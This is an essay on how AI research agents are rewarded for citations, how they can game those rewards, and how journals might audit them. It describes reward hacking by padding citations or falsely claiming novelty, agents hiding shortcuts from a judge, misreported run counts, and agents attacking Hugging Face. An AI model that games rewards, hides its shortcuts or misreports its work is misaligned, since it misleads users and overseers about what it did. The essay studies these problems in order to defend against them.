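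Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on character and judgement than on rules. It asks Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do, and not to create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. A paper that reported only one of 30 analyses would create such an impression. The constitution exempts what Anthropic calls "performative assertions", such as playing devil's advocate, as Mowshowitz explains in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. This exception could cause trouble in research, because an agent drafting "We checked every record" in its user's voice might treat the claim as hers. Readers will take the sentence as sincere, so the exception shouldn't cover it.

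OpenAI tested whether its models follow the Spec, and its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance. But the tests covered text-only interactions and left out agentic settings, where a model spends hours running code and searching, so they provide little evidence of how well research agents comply.

### How a citation reward works

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model produce many outputs, scores them, and adjusts the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Scoring is easy when a question has one short answer, but an agent rewarded only for the right answer can get full reward by guessing or by inventing the steps in between. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds a reward for covering the intermediate steps, grounding them in sources and connecting the evidence, which is available only to runs that reach the right answer. This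 prevents an agent from collecting reward for a well-sourced wrong answer, but it also means that good sourcing goes unrewarded when the answer is wrong.

A literature review has no single right answer, so the developer has to score its citations directly. The basic method dates from 2023, when researchers at Princeton introduced ALCE, a benchmark that used a second model to check whether the cited passages supported each sentence. On one of its question sets, even the best models' answers lacked complete citation support about half the time. ALCE only measured citation quality, but newer systems use similar checks as a training signal.

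Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, give the formulas for such a reward. They trained a small open model to search the web and scientific papers and write long answers with citations. A second language model acts as the judge. The scoring works as follows:

1. The system splits the answer into claims and lists the sources cited for each.
2. It checks that every cited source is among the extracts the agent retrieved, which exposes invented references.
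3. For each claim with citations, the judge reads the cited extracts together and rates their support as full (1), partial (0.5) or none (0). This is the claim's recall, r.
4. The judge also decides whether those extracts are relevant to the claim (1) or not (0). This is its precision, p.
5. For each claim without citations, the judge decides whether it needs one. If it does, r is 0, and if it doesn't, r is 1. In both cases p is 1.
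6. Each claim scores 2rp/(r + p), or 0 if r and p are both 0, and the system averages these scores over all the claims.

A claim with relevant but only partial support therefore scores 2 × 0.5 × 1/1.5, or about 0.67. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) weights this kind of average at 0.6 and valid citation formatting at 0.4, so an answer with perfectly formatted citations that support nothing would still get 0.4.

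Shao and colleagues tested their model on a benchmark that scores both the content and the citations of answers to questions about scientific literature. The starting model, given search tools, scored 57.2. It reached 72.3 after training on examples written by GPT-5, and 88.3 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 79.6 and cost about a thousand times as much per question.

The citation reward may have contributed little to that improvement. When Shao and colleagues split a training run in two and switched the citation reward off in one branch, both branches performed about equally well. They attribute the gains to a different reward, based on a checklist of criteria written for each question. The model had already learned how to cite from examples written by GPT-5, which may be why the citation reward made little difference. The experiment doesn't show how much the reward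 would help a model that cites badly.

### Three agents and ten claims

Suppose three agents write drafts on the same topic, each draft makes ten claims that need a source, and each correct citation supports a different claim. Precision usually means the share of citations that support their claim, and recall means the share of claims needing a source that have one. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low.

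| Agent | Citations | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average under Shao and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| B | 20 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 |

F1 ranks the agents sensibly. Agent A makes no false citations but leaves six claims without a source. Agent B covers eight claims but mixes the useful references with twelve useless ones. Agent C cites almost as accurately as A and covers almost as many claims as B.

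The last column shows how much the details of a reward matter. Suppose B attaches two citations to every claim, and eight of the ten pairs include a correct one. Under Shao and colleagues' rule, the judge reads each pair together and can give full marks if either citation supports the claim, so B isn't penalized for the extra citations. B's readers would still have to look up twelve useless references, and the people who wrote those works would get citations they hadn't earned. A developer can avoid this by having the judge rate each citation separately.

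If the drafts' main method had appeared in a 2016 paper that none of the three agents cites, the numbers in the table would be the same. Precision depends only on the citations a draft contains, and recall only on the claims it makes, so an agent could get a perfect score while presenting somebody else's method as its own.

The false claim can even raise C's reward. If C adds the sentence "To our knowledge, this method is new", the judge may well decide that it needs no source, since there is no obvious paper to cite for the absence of earlier work. The sentence then scores 1, and C's average rises from 0.80 to 9/11, or about 0.82.

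### Earning the reward without giving credit

An agent can raise its score by padding. If C adds ten uncontroversial sentences and cites a well-known review article for each, its average rises from 0.8 to 0.9, even though its two faulty citations remain. Padding also directs credit to papers that already have plenty of it.

A can raise its score even more, from 0.4 to 1.0, by deleting the six claims for which it found no source. Those claims may be the comparisons with rival methods, which readers most need. A separate reward for content limits this, because answers that omit important points score lower on it.

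An agent can also write a claim from memory and look for a supporting page afterwards. The reward can't distinguish this from citing a source the agent used. Citing late is sometimes right, since an author who discovers earlier work after finishing a proof ought to cite it. But a page can support a claim without deserving credit for it. The AI Scientist, for example, wrongly credited the LSTM to a later work. If that work describes the network accurately, a judge that checks only for support will accept the reference. To reward correct credit, the developer would have to make the judge check who introduced the idea, and give it the means to find out.

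A reward for support can encourage copying too. The judge's instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* describe a fully supported statement as one "almost identical" to the matching part of the source. An agent trained on that standard has a reason to stay close to the source's wording. Even if it cites the source, copying the wording without quotation marks could still be plagiarism. Shao and colleagues give word-for-word copying as an example of how a model might inflate its citation precision. They have another model read the answers during training and write new criteria that penalise such tricks. In a small test, this reduced a different problem, inserting irrelevant Python code into a literature survey.

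Even a good judge sees only the extract the agent retrieved, so it can miss a limitation stated elsewhere in the paper. Shao and colleagues also found that the models with the highest reward in training weren't always the best on outside benchmarks, and suspect that models learn to score well with the specific judge used in training. Developers therefore need to test citations with a different judge, and preferably also have people check them against the full papers.

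### Rewarding a search for earlier work

A developer who wants agents to find the 2016 paper could reward them for searching before they claim novelty. If the developer rewarded each search, agents would run many easy searches. Rewarding novelty would be worse, because an agent that searches badly finds less earlier work and looks more original. And if the developer only penalised false claims of novelty, agents could avoid the penalty by never claiming novelty, even when a result is new.

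A better reward would depend on what the agent finds. The developer could train it partly on results that are already in the literature, such as the neglected Erdős problems with forgotten solutions, and pay as much for locating the old proof as for producing a new one. For each result, the agent would state the probability p that no earlier version exists. A longer, independent search would then set y to 1 if it also found nothing and 0 if it found something, and the agent would score

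1 − (p − y)².

An agent that puts its chance of being first at 90% scores 0.99 if it is right and 0.19 if an earlier paper turns up. One that says 50% scores 0.75 either way. Under this formula, an agent gets the best average score by stating the probability it has reason to believe, so overclaiming lowers its average. It can raise its average by searching well. If its searches let it say 5% or 95%, and those probabilities were accurate, it would average about 0.95. This design is hypothetical, and it could only be as good as the independent search, which would also miss some disguised sources.

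The checklists in *DR Tulu* come closest to training agents to give credit in practice. Before training, the system searches the web for each question, and a language model writes criteria based on the results. Shao and colleagues found that 56% of these criteria named specific content that an answer should include, compared with 22% of criteria that a model wrote from memory. Such a criterion could name an earlier paper, and answers that omitted it would lose points.

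The system also writes new criteria during training, after comparing several answers to the same question. If one run finds the 2016 paper, a new criterion can reward mentioning it, so the runs that missed it score lower. Leaving out these added criteria lowered average performance by up to two points.

However, the comparison can't help if no run finds the paper, because the system deletes an added criterion when every answer gets the same score on it. Even a permanent criterion would have almost no effect, because this type of training depends on differences between the answers to a question. So the method strengthens searches that already succeed sometimes. To teach agents to recognise a method under another name, a developer would probably have to start with lightly disguised sources, which some runs would find, and make the disguises harder to see through as the agent improved.

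### Training models to confess

Agents also need to report their own conduct truthfully, and rewarding them for good references doesn't teach them to do this. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced a method for training it, which the company called an early proof of concept. After answering, the model writes a confession that reports whether it broke instructions or took unintended shortcuts. The trainer scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the answer's score.

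The cycle-lane study shows why the separation matters. Suppose an agent scores 1 for its paper if it takes the shortcut of trying 30 analyses and reporting the best, but 0.6 if it runs the one analysis it planned. The trainer subtracts 0.5 whenever the agent admits the shortcut or the judge discovers it, and the judge discovers 30% of hidden shortcuts. An agent that admits the shortcut gets 0.5, while one that hides it averages 0.85 (1 − 0.3 × 0.5), so training teaches the agent to hide it.

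When the confession is rewarded separately, the agent earns 1 for the paper whether it confesses or denies what it did. An honest confession earns another 1. A false denial earns 1 only when the judge misses it, for an average of 0.7, so the agent now does better by confessing. OpenAI compares this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in, collect the reward and keep what they gained.

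The method's main limitation is that the agent still gets 1 for the shortcut and 0.6 for the honest analysis, so it will go on taking shortcuts. Confession training can make the account of the research more truthful without making the research any better. Somebody has to read the confession and act on it, in this case by running the planned analysis or reporting all 30.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI found that its model misbehaved and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This result is less reassuring if the model rarely misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 80% of cases, it failed to confess about one time in 18 when it did so, but if it misbehaved in only 20%, that rises to more than one in five.

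OpenAI expects models to confess honestly because telling the truth should be easier than inventing a story that convinces the judge. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, accepts that this argument probably holds today, while models are poor at predicting which lies they can get away with. But it makes the strong objection that a model can also write "this is fine", and checking that statement may be as hard as checking the original work. In the cycle-lane example, if the judge missed all the hidden shortcuts, a false denial would earn as much as an honest confession, and training would give the agent no reason to prefer the truth.

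For research agents, the objection is weakest when the session is logged, because a judge can check the agent's report against the log. The agent might report that it ran 30 analyses, skipped the check on data cleaning or never opened a paper it cites. The student in the example could use such a confession to fill in her disclosure table, including the row where nobody had checked the agent's work. The confession would go to her, not to the journal, so she would still decide what to submit.

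Neither the log nor the model can usually show where in the training data a step came from. If a trainer rewarded the agent for naming a specific source, the agent would learn to name a plausible one. The trainer should give full marks for "I don't know where this step came from" when that is true, and separately reward the agent for searching for earlier versions of the idea.

OpenAI's results don't show how well confessions would work on long research projects. Most papers written by agents without such training failed the integrity check in Lee and colleagues' benchmark. But those agents had to produce a paper, and nobody asked them for a separate account of their conduct. Researchers could ask for one at the end of each session and compare it with the files. For example, one agent reported ten runs when its logs showed nine. If such an agent answers "nine" when asked directly, the error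 arose in drafting, and better tools could probably prevent it. If it still answers "ten", it has either lost track of its work or is defending a false claim, and a confession would not warn its user.

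## Checking whether agents and their users comply

An agent may repeat a false claim when its user asks about it, and some users will never ask, so editors and readers need their own checks. They usually have only the manuscript, where they can find a copied sentence or an invented reference but can rarely tell whose idea the paper contains. Other evidence has to come from the authors, as records of the work or answers to questions about it.

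### Checks on the manuscript

Four kinds of check need only the text, and the fifth also needs a secret key from the company that runs the model.

| Check | What a hit shows | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference checker | The cited work can't be found, or its details are wrong | A real work that doesn't support the claim | Seconds per reference, plus a person to confirm hits |
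| Text-matching software | Two documents share wording | Paraphrase and borrowed ideas | An editor's time to read the matches |
| Search for matching ideas | An earlier paper resembles this one | Well-disguised sources, and papers outside the collection | Often more than an hour of a specialist's time |
| Detector of AI-written text | The wording resembles a model's | An agent's ideas or analysis, if a person wrote them up | False accusations |
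| Watermark | One company's model probably produced the text | Text from any model without the watermark | Cooperation from the company |

Published accuracy figures don't always measure what an editor needs to know. Maxim Topaz gives an accuracy of 91% for the Lancet audit, which presumably means that about 91% of the references it flagged were fake. If the audit had been wrong about 9% of all the references it checked, its errors would have far outnumbered the fakes it reported.

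A text match is the easiest evidence to judge, because an editor can compare the two passages directly. Someone still has to check each match, since quotations and standard descriptions of methods also match. A report that finds little matching text is weak evidence against plagiarism, because the AI rewrites that reached journals had abnormally low similarity to their originals.

For idea searches, the best system in the 2026 plagiarism competition found a known source 85% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often it would cast suspicion on an original paper. If each search returned ten candidates and each candidate took ten minutes to read, a journal with 1,000 manuscripts would need almost 1,700 hours to read the results. *Autonomous Research Agents* recommends that authors who report their own novelty search name where they searched and have someone independently verify a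 sample, because a model's check of its own work is weak evidence.

Detectors of AI-written text vary widely in accuracy. Audits put the error rate of the one NeurIPS used below 0.1%, but OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because it was too inaccurate. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, note that rewording weakens some detectors and that errors disproportionately affect people who aren't native English speakers. Their main objection is that detecting AI-written text doesn't establish whether someone broke the rules. A reviewer who writes her own assessment and has a model correct the English follows most conferences' rules, but a detector may flag her text. Pasting a confidential manuscript into a consumer chatbot breaks the rules even if the reviewer writes every word of the review herself.

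Watermarks have the same limitation. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half in a new way at each word, and the model slightly favours words from one half. Ordinary text of 200 words should contain about 100 from the favoured halves, give or take seven, so 140 would be strong evidence that the model wrote it. This evidence matters if the journal prohibits AI-written text. If the journal allows it with disclosure, the watermark is useful only for checking whether the disclosure is true. In either case, it never shows where the ideas came from.

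### From a flag to a penalty

Suppose a checker flags 70% of manuscripts that contain copied ideas and 5% of those that don't. How much an editor can trust a flag depends on how common copying is.

| In 1,000 manuscripts | If 100 contain copied ideas | If 20 contain copied ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 70 | 14 |
| False alarms | 45 | 49 |
| Copied ideas missed | 30 | 6 |
| Share of flags that are right | 61% | 22% |

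The checker performs equally well in both columns. In the second, a journal that automatically rejected every flagged manuscript would reject 49 innocent authors along with 14 who had copied. No editor knows which column describes her journal. Editors can't use Gupta and Pruthi's 24% to find out, because a journal receives an unknown mixture of human and AI work.

A better tool reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia imagine a conference with 20,000 submissions and a detector that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags only 1% of compliant papers. If 5% of the papers broke the rules, it would flag 800 of them and 190 compliant papers. If only 1% did, it would flag 160 of them and 198 compliant papers.

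Flagged manuscripts should therefore get a closer look. If a specialist read the 63 flagged manuscripts in the second column, confirmed 13 of the 14 real cases and wrongly confirmed two of the other 49, 87% of the confirmed cases would be real. At an hour each, this would take 63 hours, rather than 1,000 hours to read every manuscript. The specialist shouldn't see the software's score for each manuscript, or she may defer to it.

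Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose a graduated set of responses: no action, requests for clarification and structured disclosure, a human investigation, and finally a penalty. Each step requires stronger evidence. They also want conferences to decide, before any cases arrive, what rate of false accusations to tolerate. Accused authors also need evidence they can dispute, such as an alleged match with a particular paper, because they can't do much with a detector score of 0.87.

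### Asking authors about their own paper

*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) proposes a supervised exam in which authors answer questions about their own manuscript. The name combines the GRE, a test for graduate admissions, with the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The author uploads the paper and states what she contributed. A language model then writes questions about that part and grades her answers. She must identify the correct version of a reported fact, justify a choice that the paper doesn't explain, explain a background concept, and describe when the method would fail.

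The exam is meant to measure an author's "capacity to verify", the knowledge and reasoning she needs to assess her contribution critically. She can have this capacity without having verified anything.

In the trial, 31 researchers, mostly in computing and cognitive science, answered eight questions about one of their own papers and eight about an unfamiliar paper they had received the day before. They had up to 15 minutes for each paper. They averaged 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.90, meaning that a random score from the first group would be higher than a random score from the second 90% of the time. Without the multiple-choice questions, which participants could answer by searching the document, the AUC rose to 0.93. One participant had an AI system explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand and still scored 1.3 on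 it, compared with 51 on their own.

These results are promising, but the exam is far from accurate enough to decide who gets published. Payan and colleagues put the best false-positive rate at around 20%, so about one genuine author in five would fail. If 100 of 1,000 authors didn't understand their papers, the exam would wrongly fail about 180 of the other 900. Even if it caught all 100, only about 36% of the authors it failed would deserve to fail. A lower pass mark would fail fewer genuine authors but pass more authors who don't understand their papers.

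Authors failed for many reasons besides ignorance. Sixteen participants disagreed with some of the grading, three got questions that only a co-author could answer, and others struggled with the time limit, the typing or the English. Three junior researchers did worse on their own paper than on the unfamiliar one. The exam may also partly test knowledge of the field. One participant scored 50.6 on an unfamiliar paper in their own area after five minutes' preparation, close to the 53.1 they scored on their own paper. The study found no significant difference between papers inside and outside participants' fields, but it had so few participants that it could easily have missed one.

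The trial also didn't include the most important case, a user who has spent a week studying a paper that her agent wrote. She might well pass, and for accountability she should, because she could answer for the work. The two mathematicians who checked Claude's August theorem could probably pass an exam on it, although neither of them discovered it. Passing is therefore weak evidence of who deserves credit. None of the four kinds of question covers where an idea came from. Examiners could test attribution by asking the author to name the closest earlier method and explain how hers differs. At present, the exam would work best as a conversation after another check has raised a doubt.

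### How a provenance record would work

A provenance record gives the checker evidence about the work itself. For an agent, it should list every search, page opened, program run and file changed, as well as the prompts and settings. *Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording human edits too, so that readers can distinguish the model's draft from the authors' decisions. The paper demonstrates the idea on a literature review and summarises the record on a one-page card showing the model, its settings, the available files and who checked the output. This shows that such a record is feasible, but not that it would help reviewers catch more faults.

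The record has to include failures. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) recommends keeping every attempt to pass a check, including reruns and manual interventions, in a ledger that people can add to but not edit. It also proposes that a named person sign a statement about the process, modelled on a US law that makes company officers personally certify financial disclosures.

Cryptographic hashes, which change if anyone alters a file, can reveal tampering with the log. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If the student in the cycle-lane study edits or deletes analysis 12, the hash stored in entry 13 will no longer match the entry before it. She could hide the change by recalculating all the later hashes, so the system also sends the latest hash to an outside repository every day. After that, any change to an earlier entry produces a mismatch with the repository's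 copy. The hashes reveal nothing about the research.

Who holds the log also matters, because a student who keeps the only copy can lose it, and an AI company that keeps it may be her competitor. A sensible arrangement would be for her university to store the log and an independent repository to store the hashes, with the agent able to add entries but not change them. *ClawXiv* (2026), an archive for research by people and AI systems, plans something similar for drafts, with an unchangeable AI layer beneath signed layers of human editing. Current practice is well behind this. Of 24 research-agent systems examined in *Autonomous Research Agents*, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released execution traces or the random seeds needed to repeat a run.

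Even an unaltered log can be incomplete. The student could run the 30 analyses from a second account and start the official log with the best one. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) notes more generally that proving a disclosure matches a stored source doesn't prove the source was complete. The log also misses whatever the model learned in training and whatever the student heard from a colleague or another chatbot.

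*A practical risk framework for large language model use* argues that logging every interaction is neither practical nor necessary, and that researchers should instead describe what the models did and how they checked the output. That seems right for a conversation with a model about wording. But an agent's software can log its actions automatically, and most of the effort goes into reading the log. Researchers could keep complete logs of agents' work, and checkers could read them only when they have a reason to.

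### A protocol for challenging a published claim

A complete record can still mislead if its parts belong to different versions of the paper. Suppose the student approves the sentence "Cities with new lanes had fewer injuries", and the agent then changes it to "New lanes reduced injuries". Her approval and the analysis are both genuine, but they apply only to the earlier, weaker claim.

Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, designed a protocol to prevent this. Before publication, software checks six things about the exact version that readers will see:

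- Evidence: the record contains the support that each claim requires.
- Runs and files: the required analyses are present, and nobody has replaced their outputs.
- Measurement: the record states what the researchers measured and what they didn't.
- Approval: an authorised person approved this version.
- Display: the published page matches the approved version, including its limitations.
- Later history: people can add challenges, corrections and withdrawals without erasing what came before.

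Each check ends in a pass, a specific fault or a statement that the software can't verify the point. A strong result on one check can't make up for a failure on another. The measurement check can accept an honest "not measured" but not a blank entry. If all six checks pass, the software issues a permit for one publication, and any material edit requires a new permit.

Tiltack and colleagues tested the protocol's logic on ten simplified models. An exhaustive search of 110,764 possible states found no violation of the rules, and 76 deliberately unsafe set-ups failed in the expected ways. They then paired two programs that create records with two that check them. All four pairings gave the expected answer in 183 scored cases, but this agreement is weak evidence that the rules are right. The developers had already adjusted the programs to work together, partly by aligning them with known outcomes,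 and in one unscored case all four pairings accepted a record even though the specification was ambiguous.

They also built an alternative from existing security tools. At first, it published four records with malformed measurement entries that the protocol had refused. After they added a rule for such entries, it blocked those records too. A journal could get much of the protocol's protection by adding the right rules to tools it already has.

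The protocol has not yet had a field trial, and an authorised person can still approve a false claim. It can't detect an input that nobody declared, or a later challenge that somebody left out of a reader's copy. For attribution, undeclared inputs are the more serious gap. If the student takes Byeongjun Park's method and doesn't list his paper as a source, all six checks can pass. The protocol would help him afterwards by letting him challenge a particular claim in a particular version. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* suggests that such a challenge should also state the grounds, the counter-evidence, the requested remedy and a deadline for the reply.

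### Who should check whom

Journals are well placed to check authors because they can make a record a condition of publication. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes records showing whether each claim rests on a formal proof, a computation or no check, and which choices a person made. It adds that a passing check certifies only what the software examined, which may differ from what the author claims. Editors therefore still have to compare the author's claim with what the software checked.

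A journal could discourage researchers from hiding their use of agents by requesting full logs for a random 5% of papers. Suppose these audits exposed every hidden use, and disclosing an agent raised a paper's chance of rejection by 10 percentage points. Hiding the agent would then benefit a researcher only if getting caught were less than twice as bad as a rejection. Random selection also avoids singling out people whose English triggers an AI-text detector.

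Universities can interview staff and examine their accounts, which journals can't do. But universities also benefit from their researchers' papers and grants, so an investigation should include somebody from outside. Constant monitoring would be excessive. Johnson (2026), in *Provenance, Not Prohibition*, wants journals to build a culture of transparent use instead of surveillance, and Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia warn that a conference that logs reviewers' keystrokes has replaced one failure of governance with another. A university could keep its logs sealed until it receives a specific complaint, then open only the relevant part.

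AI companies need outside auditors too. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in the Navier–Stokes dispute, OpenAI relied on its own investigation to rule out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. The company has since announced that an independent group of mathematicians, hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, will advise it on assessing and communicating results. The group may improve later announcements, but it would need access to logs and training data to settle a dispute like Buckmaster's. The Clay Mathematics Institute says its rules govern credit for the problem, but it has limited leverage over a company that has said it won't claim the prize.

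Outsiders have previously reconstructed what a large group of agents did. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Independent investigators later counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board and about 700 in the attack. An audit of credit would need access similar to what those investigators had.

Privacy is a stronger reason for withholding records than trade secrecy. The patients in the cycle-lane data never agreed to let an auditor read their records. For such cases, *Disclosure is not documentation* recommends redaction or private records. A company that announces a theorem has chosen to seek public credit, and it can protect its methods without refusing an audit. An auditor bound to confidentiality could work on the company's premises and compare Buckmaster's drafts with the logs and training data, without showing the drafts to the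 company's research staff.

*Scientific slop*, an article on AI and genomics, argues that institutions need to be able to sanction AI systems and, when necessary, exclude them from the scientific record. Such penalties would be an unfair response to one careless user, but easier to justify for an agent that repeatedly failed a public test of attribution.

### A test with planted sources

Ordinary papers are poor test material because nobody knows everything that influenced them. An outside body could avoid this by planting the earlier work itself. It would need perhaps 25 small, unpublished methods that work, each solving part of a research task. Researchers might be willing to lend such results, since Lee and colleagues obtained unpublished follow-up ideas for 15 papers from the papers' authors.

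The test would run as follows:

1. The testers describe each method in a short paper and put it in a closed collection with several thousand real papers. They also add decoys on the same topic that don't contain the method.
2. They register the model, the budget and the material the agent may use, and keep a record that others can replay. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) requires this for audits of agents' discoveries.
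3. The agent attempts each task four times with the planted paper in the collection and four times without it, and drafts a paper each time. It has no other access to the literature.
4. Specialists who don't know which runs included the planted paper judge whether each draft uses the method.
5. The testers check whether the draft credits the planted paper for the method, cites a decoy for it or calls the method new.

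The runs without the planted paper show how often the agent works out the method by itself. The decoys prevent it from getting a perfect score by citing everything it opened. *ProvenAI* (2026) similarly distinguishes documents that a system nominally used from documents that affected its output.

Suppose that in the 100 runs with the planted paper, the agent opens it 80 times, uses its method in 60 of those runs and credits it in 45. In the 100 runs without it, the agent uses the method only six times, so most of the 60 uses probably came from the paper. The agent's attribution rate is 45 out of 60, or 75%. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 63% to 84%, and the real uncertainty is larger because four runs share each method. If nine of the 15 uncredited drafts also call the method new, those nine are the most serious failures, because the agent claimed the discovery after reading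 the earlier paper.

The testers could then make the task harder. In some runs, the planted paper would describe the method in different terms from the task, to test whether the agent recognises it under another name. In others, the user would say that she thinks the method is new, or ask for a shorter reference list. If an agent credits the paper in the basic test but not when the user discourages it, the basic score overstates how reliably the agent gives credit.

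This test covers only what an agent reads during a session. Testing attribution of training data would still require retraining the model, which is affordable only for small models. Agents may also recognise the test and cite more carefully than usual. Developers could train on planted papers that become public. The outside body would need to keep the papers secret, replace them for each round and make the tasks look like ordinary work.
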